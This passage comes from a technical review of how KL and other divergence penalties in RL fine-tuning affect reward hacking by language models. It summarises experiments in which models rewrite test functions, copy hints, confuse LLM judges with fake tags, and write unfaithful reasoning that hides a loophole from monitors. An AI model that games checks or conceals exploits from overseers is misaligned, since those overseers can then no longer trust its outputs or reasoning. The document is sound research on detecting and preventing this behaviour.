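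Moya and colleagues describe the same departure using the gradients of whole groups of responses (correct responses, exploits and rejected responses). Each group has a direction, which is the change to the weights that raises the group's probability fastest. They prove that the exploits' share of accepted responses grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term, which can have either sign, measures whether changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct responses. The second, which is never negative, is the exploits' current share multiplied by the squared distance between the directions for exploits and correct responses. Exploits that are already common therefore tend to gain further, which the tilted optimum rules out when rewards are equal.

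In their language-model experiment, the task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. If the model reproduced that mixture, about half of the accepted responses in the tilted optimum would be correct at any β. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

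Whether the exploit overtakes honest behavior can depend on its initial share of accepted responses. In a simpler simulation with exact gradients, correctness rose when that share was 10% and fell when it was 50%. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell.

### What the model cannot represent

The tilted optimum may also be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example that can be computed exactly. The responses are sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, and the checker accepts those whose first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the reference model produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot check whether the third matches the first.

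As β approaches zero, the tilted optimum keeps all nine passing sequences in their original proportions. The handicapped policy can't do that, but it can pass reliably by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that consist of a single repeated token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The six passing sequences that mix tokens would make up about 49% of the reference model's filtered output, but the policy rarely produces them.

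A difference in pass rate counts in proportion to 1/β, while a policy's distance from the reference model counts the same at every β. When β is small enough, the best available policy is therefore the one that passes most reliably, even if it is very different from the tilted optimum. Gradient training can fail in the same way even when the policy can represent the right distribution. A version of the policy that could do so also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference model.

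For a coding model, limits on what the network can learn favor exploits that are easy to carry out reliably. Suppose the reference model tampers 1% of the time and 5% of its honest attempts pass. If the policy is unrestricted, tampering never exceeds 17% of the tilted optimum, because the optimum also raises the probability of honest attempts that pass. Now suppose the network can learn to pass honestly at most 90% of the time but can tamper successfully every time. A policy that is always honest and passes 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the reference. One that always tampers has a divergence of 4.6 nats and earns 0.1 more reward on average. Constant tampering therefore has the higher objective once β is below 0.1/2.2, or about 0.045, a threshold that doesn't exist for an unrestricted policy.

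## What experiments with KL penalties have found

Few experiments have varied a KL penalty while tracking an exploit, and hardly any of these report the exploit's probability before training. Most therefore show what happens far from the dominance threshold and give little information about where that threshold is.

### Learned rewards: the penalty as early stopping

The best-known early result comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the large one had labeled. Then they trained a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the small models, using PPO. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose, peaked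 and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the curve

true reward = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the true reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At a given divergence, penalized runs earned more training reward, but their true reward was not measurably higher. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

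This fits the idealized training equation, under which stopping an unpenalized run early is equivalent to adding a penalty. PPO does not follow that equation exactly, as the penalized runs' extra training reward at equal divergence shows. The tilted optimum earns the most training reward possible for its divergence, so the penalized runs were presumably closer to it, but their true reward was no higher.

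This experiment can't locate a dominance threshold, because the scores vary continuously and no separate class of exploits competes with honest behavior. Gao and colleagues point out that the true reward would never fall if the reward being optimized were true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, so the decline they observed is evidence against that model. They also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for both the improvement and the later decline, so a given number of nats doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of exploitation across training methods.

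### The same optimum, different results

Ackermann and colleagues found that the path a training run takes can matter as much as its target. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. For Pythia 1B, they tried fixed KL penalty coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, and coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 for runs that periodically reset the reference model. The table shows how often the large reward model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

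| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

If every round converged, training for 1,500 steps at β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps would end near the tilted optimum for β = 0.3/7.5, or 0.04. The fixed coefficients tried for Pythia 1B spanned a range that includes 0.04, yet resets did much better than any of them. Lowering β on a matching schedule achieved only part of that improvement.

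They explain this by the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as the network's weights change. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They then penalized the size of the gradient directly, a method called gradient regularization. On a set of general instructions, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons with this method, 52.8% with the best KL penalty, and 44.2% with neither. Their theory assumes continuous responses with normally distributed noise, an assumption that text does not meet, and they acknowledge that the reward can also be wrong in a region where it is flat.

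Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying close to a reference model can increase reward hacking. They first used DPO to train Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of response pairs with AI-generated ratings, with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Then they trained each version by reinforcement learning on school math problems, against three small reward models. Their damage score adds up the amount by which growth in the training reward exceeds growth in accuracy. The score rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

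This is weak evidence. The penalty in the second stage also scaled with β, so the experiment changed two things at once. Three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap between training reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, and the damage score ignores negative values. At the lowest β the gap swung to about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting score near zero. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety at high β, but the three models had almost the same entropy after the first stage. The derivation in their appendix also implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their explanation.

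### Coding tasks with known loopholes

The UK AI Security Institute's experiments more closely resemble a contest between an exploit and honest behavior. In their main setting, Golechha and colleagues used a system prompt that described the three loopholes and told the models not to use them. They trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to exploit the loopholes at most of these values. They ran a further sweep up to β = 0.1 on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Exploits spread faster at lower β, and detailed descriptions of the loopholes worked best.

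All of these coefficients were probably far below the break-even value. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and honest attempts passed less than 2% of the time, so the exploit's raw reward advantage was about 3.9. The training algorithm, DAPO, divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, which leaves an advantage of about 2 or more. Even an exact KL penalty would then hold back only exploits with an L above 100 nats at β = 0.02, or above 20 nats at β = 0.1. An exploit that the prompt describes in detail is unlikely to be that rare, and the GRPO-style penalty in these experiments restrains rare exploits even less.

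The results therefore agree with the formula, but they would look much the same if the true threshold were several times higher or lower than predicted. The penalty's effect on the speed of takeover is a little more informative. For an exploit with an L of 7, the idealized equation predicts that the penalty delays takeover by 4% at β = 0.02 and by 23% at β = 0.1, so a clear difference should appear only near the top of the range of β.

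Changing the exploit's starting probability had larger effects. With β fixed at 0.02, Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model under six system prompts. The model learned to exploit under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for exploits and latest when it forbade them. This order is expected if the prompt changes L.

In another setting, the researchers removed the descriptions of the loopholes from the prompt and instead first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them. Without a description, the original models never used the loopholes, and they did so only very rarely after training on the documents. When the models were then trained with no KL penalty, both Olmo models learned to exploit the loopholes in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit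 them.

With β at zero, any exploit that earns more than honest behavior eventually dominates, so a KL penalty cannot explain why the GPT-OSS models failed to learn the exploit. More likely, training hardly ever sampled it. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero and the model then learned to exploit again, more robustly. None of the equations account for this, and Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for it.

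### The penalty's effect on written reasoning

In June 2026, UK AISI published *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up by the same three researchers. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds, both with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) and without one. The models learned to exploit either way, but the penalty changed the reasoning they wrote before their code. The reasoning generally described the exploit when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it tended to describe an ordinary attempt at the problem even though the code then used a loophole, which the researchers call unfaithful reasoning. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

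The exponential tilt suggests an interpretation, though the researchers did not test it in this form. Several kinds of response end in the same exploit and earn the same reward, and the tilted optimum keeps them in the reference model's proportions. For example, if the reference model writes ordinary reasoning and then exploits in 0.9% of responses, and openly plans the exploit in 0.1%, then 90% of the exploits in the optimum follow ordinary reasoning at every positive β. With no penalty, every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so training can drift toward either.

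The GRPO-style penalty probably strengthens this preference because it depends heavily on the number of unlikely tokens, and a long plan to cheat contains many more of them than a one-line exploit does. Consistent with this, divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in runs with unfaithful reasoning. The researchers' leading hypothesis is similar. They suggest that if a model can exploit without reasoning about it, the reasoning earns no reward, so nothing opposes the penalty's pull toward ordinary text. The penalty could therefore have this effect even though it made up only 2 to 3% of the training loss.

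Two variations support this account. Applying the penalty to the code but not the reasoning cut unfaithful reasoning to about half. Deducting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, compared with the 4 points awarded for passing, nearly eliminated it. Under an exact penalty at β = 0.02, a raw reward difference of 0.5 offsets 25 nats of improbability, so the formula also predicts the second result unless open planning was extraordinarily rare.

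The loopholes were easy and worked on every problem, so the models could use them without reasoning. If an exploit does require reasoning, the researchers expect it to stay visible, because the reward would favor reasoning about it. They don't know whether leading developers use KL penalties. If developers do, a penalty too weak to prevent an exploit could still hide it from anyone who monitors the model's reasoning.

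### When honest answers already earn reward

Ackermann and colleagues report that a small KL penalty made a large difference in one experiment. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school math problems, using either a program that checked the answer or a language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score, which they rescaled to between 0 and 2. Without any penalty, the smaller model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

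| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

For the larger model, the penalty made the difference between 1.9% and 55.5%. The reward threshold may explain this difference. The model already solved over a third of the problems, and a correct answer presumably earned close to the maximum score from the judge, so the exploit's score advantage must have been small. If the exploit's initial probability was one in a thousand, it was about 5.9 nats less likely than a correct answer. An exact penalty at β = 0.05 would keep the exploit less likely unless the judge scored it at least 0.30 points higher. Without a penalty, any lasting score advantage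 would be enough for the exploit to overtake correct answers.

That explanation assumes a starting rate and a score that the paper doesn't measure. The experiments with the larger model were also each run only once, without tuning β. With a reliable checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

### Experiments that set or measure the starting rate

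*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how training before reinforcement learning can determine which exploit appears. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit through reinforcement learning alone, reaching a peak rate of about 60% by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to exploit only after supervised fine-tuning, but then reached about 96%, always by rewriting the checking function so that it returned "True". The models differ in size, so the comparison is not clean, but the difference is what one would expect if fine-tuning makes one form of the exploit much more likely than the others.

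In a benchmark of training interventions, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems and can pass by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses, so L was about 7.0. Training used 256 responses per step, or about one attempt every four steps at that rate. In every run without an intervention, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models exploited the loophole in 79% of responses on test problems.

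In another 14% of responses, the model replaced the test function even though its solution was correct. Among correct solutions, replacing the function had thus gone from very rare to common, although it added no reward. This change could not occur under the tilted optimum at any β. Possible explanations are shared parameters and the model's uncertainty about whether its solution would pass.

The benchmark's interventions change the reward or the training data. Subtracting 3 points whenever a perfect monitor detected an exploit kept exploits near zero. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one run in three still learned to exploit. Because one in ten exploits escaped the penalty, an exploit still earned more on average than a failed honest attempt (0.8 points versus 0.5).

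### Comparing the results with the threshold

Li and colleagues' tiny multiplication model comes closest to a quantitative test because every reference probability is known. On each problem, they taught it to give the accepted wrong answer about 3 to 4% of the time and the right answer between 1% and 87% of the time. At β = 0.3, the tilt multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 28. Applying this to the taught probabilities predicts an average accuracy of about 82% and no change in the mix of accepted answers. Training with that penalty produced both results.

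Without a KL penalty, training results no longer agree with the formula. Under the formula, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one on about 3 of the 64 problems, or 5%. After training without the penalty, the wrong answer was more likely on 2% of problems when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and on 16% when all problems accepted the same wrong answer.

The next table compares the studies. "Unknown" means that no measurement is available, and the reward advantages for DAPO and GRPO are after normalization.

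| Study | β | Δ | L in nats | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several values | Continuous | Unknown | No single threshold | Penalty acted like early stopping |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | 0.03–0.08 fixed, 0.2–0.4 with resets | Continuous | Unknown | Similar optimum for matched β | Resets usually did better |
| Ackermann and colleagues, judge, 1.5B | 0 and 0.05 | Unknown | Unknown | None possible | Accuracy 1.9% and 55.5% |
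| Sahoo and colleagues | 0.31, 1.0, 2.38 | Unknown | Unknown | None possible | Damage score rose with β |
| Golechha and colleagues, loopholes in prompt | 0–0.1 | About 2 or more | Unknown, probably small | Exploit dominates | Exploits in most runs |
| Golechha and colleagues, documents only | 0 | About 2 or more | Unknown, larger | Exploit dominates if sampled | Olmo exploited, GPT-OSS did not |
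| UK AISI, follow-up | 0 and 0.02 | About 2 or more | Unknown, probably small | Exploit dominates at both | Exploits at both, less faithful reasoning at 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B benchmark | Unknown | About 2 or more | 7.0 | Exploit overtakes failed attempts if β is below about 0.29 | Exploits took over in every run |
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 0 against right answers | Known for each problem | 82% accuracy, same mix | 82.1% accuracy, same mix |

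Most of the rows with a clear prediction agree with it, but none tests whether the exploit takes over at the predicted β. The coding experiments stayed on one side of the threshold. In the multiplication experiment, correct and incorrect answers earned the same reward if they were accepted, so changing β could not make one overtake the other.

### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured an exploit's L in a language model and then varied β across the predicted threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues did this in simulation, but their policy was a list of 100 options.

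The test looks feasible with a small model. Researchers could fine-tune copies of it to use one harmless exploit at chosen rates, as *Countdown-Code* suggests is possible, and confirm each rate by sampling. They would then train each copy on problems it almost never solves, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. To match the formula, the run would need a fixed reference model, unnormalized rewards and an unbiased gradient for the KL penalty. The formula gives these final shares for the exploit:

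| β | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 0.1% | Starting rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

A low share of exploiting responses could mean that the penalty worked or that training was too slow. To tell which, researchers could start a second set of runs from a model that already exploits nearly every time, while keeping the original reference model. If the penalty determines the outcome, both sets should end at the same share.

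A third set could use GRPO's normalized rewards and its usual penalty. For an exploit that depends on a single unlikely token, the equilibrium share calculated earlier is above 90% in every cell of the table. If the exploit's share were 3% under one recipe and over 90% under the other, at the same nominal β and starting rate, that would confirm that the form of the penalty matters as much as its coefficient.

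## Penalties and reward changes that move the threshold

The dominance threshold depends on the logarithm of an exploit's rarity only because the penalty is a KL divergence. Under other penalties, the reward advantage an exploit needs can grow in proportion to its rarity or not depend on rarity at all. Developers can also move the threshold by changing the reward, the reference model or the way they select responses.

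### Where the logarithm comes from

KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences. Each applies a convex function f to the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) for every response y, then averages the result over the reference model's responses. The theory of RLHF has mostly assumed a KL penalty, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends that theory to the whole family.

The calculus argument used for KL carries over. At the optimum, for every response that keeps some probability,

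r(y) − β f′(u) = constant

where f′ is the slope of f. KL uses f(u) = u ln u, whose slope is ln u + 1, and the logarithm in the threshold is this one. When an exploit with reference probability p draws level with honest behavior, each has a probability of 50%, so their ratios are 1/(2p) and 1/(2(1 − p)). The reward advantage at that point is

Δ = β × [ f′(1/(2p)) − f′(1/(2(1 − p))) ]

For KL this is βL, as before. A chi-squared penalty charges β times the policy's average probability ratio, so f(u) = u² and

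Δ = β × [ 1/p − 1/(1 − p) ]

A one-in-a-million exploit needs a reward advantage of 13.8β under a KL penalty, and about a million β under a chi-squared penalty, to become as likely as honest behavior. The table applies the same reasoning to other penalties.

| Penalty | Δ needed by a rare exploit | Break-even β, p = 1%, Δ = 1 | Break-even β, p = one in a million, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | β/p | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
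| Square root of chi-squared | β/√p | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | βL | 0.218 | 0.072 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 2β | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.55β | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| Total variation | β | 1 | 1 |

The penalties have different units, so comparing values of β down a column means little. The useful comparison is how much each penalty's break-even β falls from the third column to the fourth. The last three penalties hardly distinguish a one-in-a-hundred exploit from a one-in-a-million one.

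### Chi-squared penalties

With two kinds of response, the chi-squared optimum has a simple form:

exploit's share = p + p(1 − p) × Δ/(2β)

until the share reaches 100%. It grows in proportion to 1/β, whereas under KL the odds grow exponentially. At β = 0.001, a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1 reaches 0.05% of responses under chi-squared and nearly 100% under KL.

A fairer comparison sets each penalty's budget just large enough to allow the same useful learning. In the earlier example, a KL budget that allows the success rate on a problem to rise from 5% to 95% would also let a one-in-a-million exploit reach 23% of responses. The same improvement requires an average probability ratio of 18, and capping the ratio at that value would limit the exploit to 0.4%. For a one-in-a-hundred exploit, the reduction is proportionally smaller, from about 70% to 42%.

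However, chi-squared penalizes harmless changes just as severely. Suppose training changes the model's style so that each response it writes is 10 nats more likely than under the reference model. The penalty is 10β under KL and about 22,000β under chi-squared. Long responses can easily accumulate a 10-nat difference, so language models need a very small chi-squared coefficient to learn anything.

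Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical argument for a chi-squared penalty. They consider a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons between reference responses. A response with probability p appears about pn times in n samples, so the data may contain almost no information about it unless n is well above 1/p. They prove that the reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly its error on reference responses times the square root of the policy's average probability ratio to the reference. Penalizing that ratio therefore discourages the policy from putting high probability on responses for which the reward model has little data.

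Their algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This is equivalent to combining chi-squared and KL penalties. The KL part keeps every probability above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and 22,026.

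They illustrate the difference with a common response worth 0.5, which makes up half of the reference model's output, and two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n). One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the n training comparisons may well contain neither, so the reward model can swap their values. The worthless response then has a reward advantage of 0.5 over the common one and an L of ln n, so with n = 10,000 the KL threshold is β = 0.054. At β = 0.01, the KL optimum almost always gives the worthless response, while the mixed penalty gives it 0.2% of the time.

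This example alone does not show that the KL penalty is inadequate. At β = 0.109, the optimal policy gives the worthless response only 1% of the time and the common one 98%. Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more elaborate example to prove that sometimes no KL coefficient works well.

### Tests against a known true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared from a different direction. They assume that the training reward (the proxy) has a positive correlation c with the true reward on the behavior of a trusted base policy, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

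gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ]

where χ² is the average probability ratio minus 1. They therefore penalize the square root of χ². For two kinds of response, the square root makes the optimum all-or-nothing: the exploit stays at its reference rate until Δ exceeds β/√p, then takes over completely.

This definition of hacking is lenient. In the running example, a weakly penalized policy that tampers 17% of the time doesn't count as hacking, because its true success rate still rose from 5% to 83%.

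The experiments tested the penalties in four simulated control problems and in RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In the control problems, the most successful penalties compared how often two policies visit each situation and take each action there, not just which actions they choose in a given situation. A small change in actions can lead to very different situations later. For example, in the glucose-monitoring simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually let blood sugar leave the healthy range. For single-turn chatbots, the two comparisons are equivalent. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty; higher is better.

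| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

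Both the KL and chi-squared penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The choice between them mattered much less, except in the gridworld. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which developers ordinarily can't do. They report that chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients, which would make it easier to use without access to the true reward.

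### Forward KL and bounded divergences

Forward KL is the reversed divergence that GRPO's usual penalty approximates. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If an exploit is very rare and its reward advantage is greater than β, Λ settles just above the exploit's reward, and the exploit's share is about 1 − β/Δ. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, that is 90%, whether the reference model produces the exploit once in a million responses or once in 10⁴³.

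GX-Chen and colleagues show that this optimum can even include responses that have zero probability under the reference model, if they earn more reward than all others. The formula for the exploit's share still gives 1 − β/Δ in that case, although the usual KL penalty would be infinite.

Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is no better. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely. If maximizing the reward is the danger, total variation is the worst possible choice, even when the reference model perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

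These differences matter only far from the reference model. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems with each direction of KL. The two penalties gave similar performance at the same divergence. They suggest this is probably because the runs stayed close to the starting model, where the two directions nearly agree.

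Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied longer training with verifiable rewards. They prove that a large enough reward gap, relative to β, concentrates the optimal policy on a single strategy under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In their competition math experiments, GRPO's accuracy eventually collapsed with either penalty, for both Qwen and Phi models. These experiments examined loss of variety rather than exploits, but they are further evidence that replacing KL with a bounded divergence does not help once the reward outweighs the penalty.

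### Capping the reward

A cap on the reward limits Δ and so lowers the β at which an exploit can dominate. Suppose a learned reward model scores ordinary answers 0, good answers 2 and a one-in-a-million exploit 10. At β = 0.5, the exploit's Δ/β against ordinary answers is 20, above its L of 13.8, so it overtakes them. With rewards capped at 2, Δ/β falls to 4 and the exploit makes up less than 0.01% of the optimal policy's probability. A cap also removes the extreme scores behind the heavy-tailed failures described earlier.

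The drawback of capping the reward is that good and excellent answers both reach the cap and so earn the same reward. Capping does not help with verifiable rewards, because a 0-or-1 reward is already capped and tampering earns no more than a correct solution does.

### Paying for rarity

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward for the opposite purpose, to make rare good responses more common. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks an "anchor" z, the response most likely under the reference model among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every other response that reaches the threshold then gets a new reward:

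new reward = r(z) + β × [ ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ]

The added term cancels the response's log-improbability relative to the anchor, so all responses above the threshold are equally likely in the tilted optimum.

In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. In drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules for the same number of reward evaluations. On creative questions, the score from a reward model not used in training rose from 1.28 with a standard algorithm to 1.45 with MARA, and to 1.60 with MARA and forward KL combined. The standard errors are about 0.1, so only the improvement to 1.60 is clear.

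MARA is safe only to the extent that a high reward means a good response. If the checker accepts an exploit, MARA removes whatever protection the penalty gave. If working solutions are treated as one response with a reference probability of 5%, and tampering as another with a probability of one in a million, then at β = 0.001 MARA adds 0.011 to the reward for tampering, which makes the two equally common. With real responses the result could be worse, because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual strings, not classes. Tampering makes the tests pass whatever else the response contains, which means that far more distinct strings pass by tampering than by solving the problem. Those strings would have most of the probability under the optimal policy. A real run would stop long before reaching that optimum, and would first have to sample the exploit.

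### Penalizing only doubtful rewards

GARDO, a method for image generators proposed by He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the samples in each batch. It selects images whose training reward ranks much higher in the batch than their scores from two other reward models do. He and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong, and that applying it everywhere slows learning and keeps the model from finding good images that the reference model lacks. In a small simulation, a strong uniform penalty prevented any gain in reward and a weak one collapsed the variety of outputs. GARDO found every high-reward cluster, including one that was very rare under the reference model.

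If the selection rule always catches an exploit, an exact KL penalty on that exploit alone gives nearly the usual threshold. A one-in-a-million exploit reaches 50% probability when Δ is 14.1β, compared with 13.8β under the full penalty. Rare good responses that the rule doesn't select can become more common without penalty. But an exploit that the other reward models also overrate is not penalized either. And if the rule always selects a tenth of the batch, most instances of an exploit go unpenalized once it fills half the batch. GARDO also resets its reference model periodically, so even a correctly applied penalty only delays takeover.

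### Best-of-n sampling

Instead of training the model, developers can draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. If an exploit outscores everything else, it wins whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In best-of-n sampling, an exploit that scores a billion has the same chance of winning as one that scores slightly above the best honest answer. An exploit with a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing in each sample needs 69 samples to win half the time, and a one-in-a-million exploit needs about 693,000. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. As with a chi-squared penalty, the requirement grows in proportion to the exploit's rarity rather than logarithmically.

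Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how to choose n in best-of-n sampling. As n grows, true quality often rises to a peak and then falls. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates that peak using responses scored by both the proxy and the true reward. It can also tune two variants, soft best-of-n, which chooses among the samples at random but favors higher scores, and best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of samples. They tested reward models with 44 million parameters against a larger one that served as the true reward, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak when there was one, and the best choice was not to optimize when the proxy was wrong from the start.

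The paper's claim that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows needs an extra condition, such as true quality rising and then falling as the proxy score rises. As a counterexample, suppose that 1% of responses are good, a higher-scoring exploit appears once in 10,000 responses, and a brilliant answer that outscores both appears once in ten million. Best-of-n then gives a good or brilliant answer about 92% of the time at n = 300, 1% at n = 100,000 and nearly always at n = 100 million.

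Calibration data also bounds the risk from exploits that nobody has seen. If 12,600 samples from a prompt contain no exploit, the probability of an exploit is below about 3 in 12,600 with 95% confidence, so best-of-50 would select one at most about 1.2% of the time. The same data only implies that L is at least 8.3, which is too weak a bound to be useful for a KL-penalized run at β = 0.001. Best-of-n requires generating n responses for every answer, and it also needs thousands of samples to find a correct solution with a probability of one in 10,000.

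### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reference model. They worry that a model trained to imitate trustworthy people gives some probability to things those people would never do. Suppose there are three equally plausible hypotheses, under which the people tamper 2%, 0.1% and 0% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these and tampers 0.7% of the time, so L is about 5.

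The alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported hypothesis assigns to it. Here the exploit's lowest probability is zero, so L is infinite and no reward advantage is enough. The lowest probabilities sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the well-supported hypotheses describes the people correctly, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, which restores the guarantee that is lost with ordinary imitation.

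Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible. They also accept that the method limits how far a system can surpass the people it imitates.

### Rare exploits and rare good solutions

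The main objection to all these penalties is that a good solution can be as rare as an exploit, and a penalty on rarity penalizes both equally. At the optimum, f′ must be the same for any two responses that earn the same reward, so any penalty with a strictly convex f multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. In the running example, tampering makes up 17% of the accepted responses under chi-squared, KL and forward KL. With 0-or-1 rewards and a single prompt, switching between these penalties only changes which β produces which policy.

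Best-of-n has the same limitation when rewards tie, and the pessimistic imitator also rules out good ideas that no person would have.

With a learned reward model, losing some good rare responses may be acceptable. The model was trained on few examples like a rare response, so a high score for one is more likely to be a mistake. This is an argument for the chi-squared penalty in RLHF, but it doesn't apply to a test suite, because tests are as reliable on an unusual correct program as on a common one.

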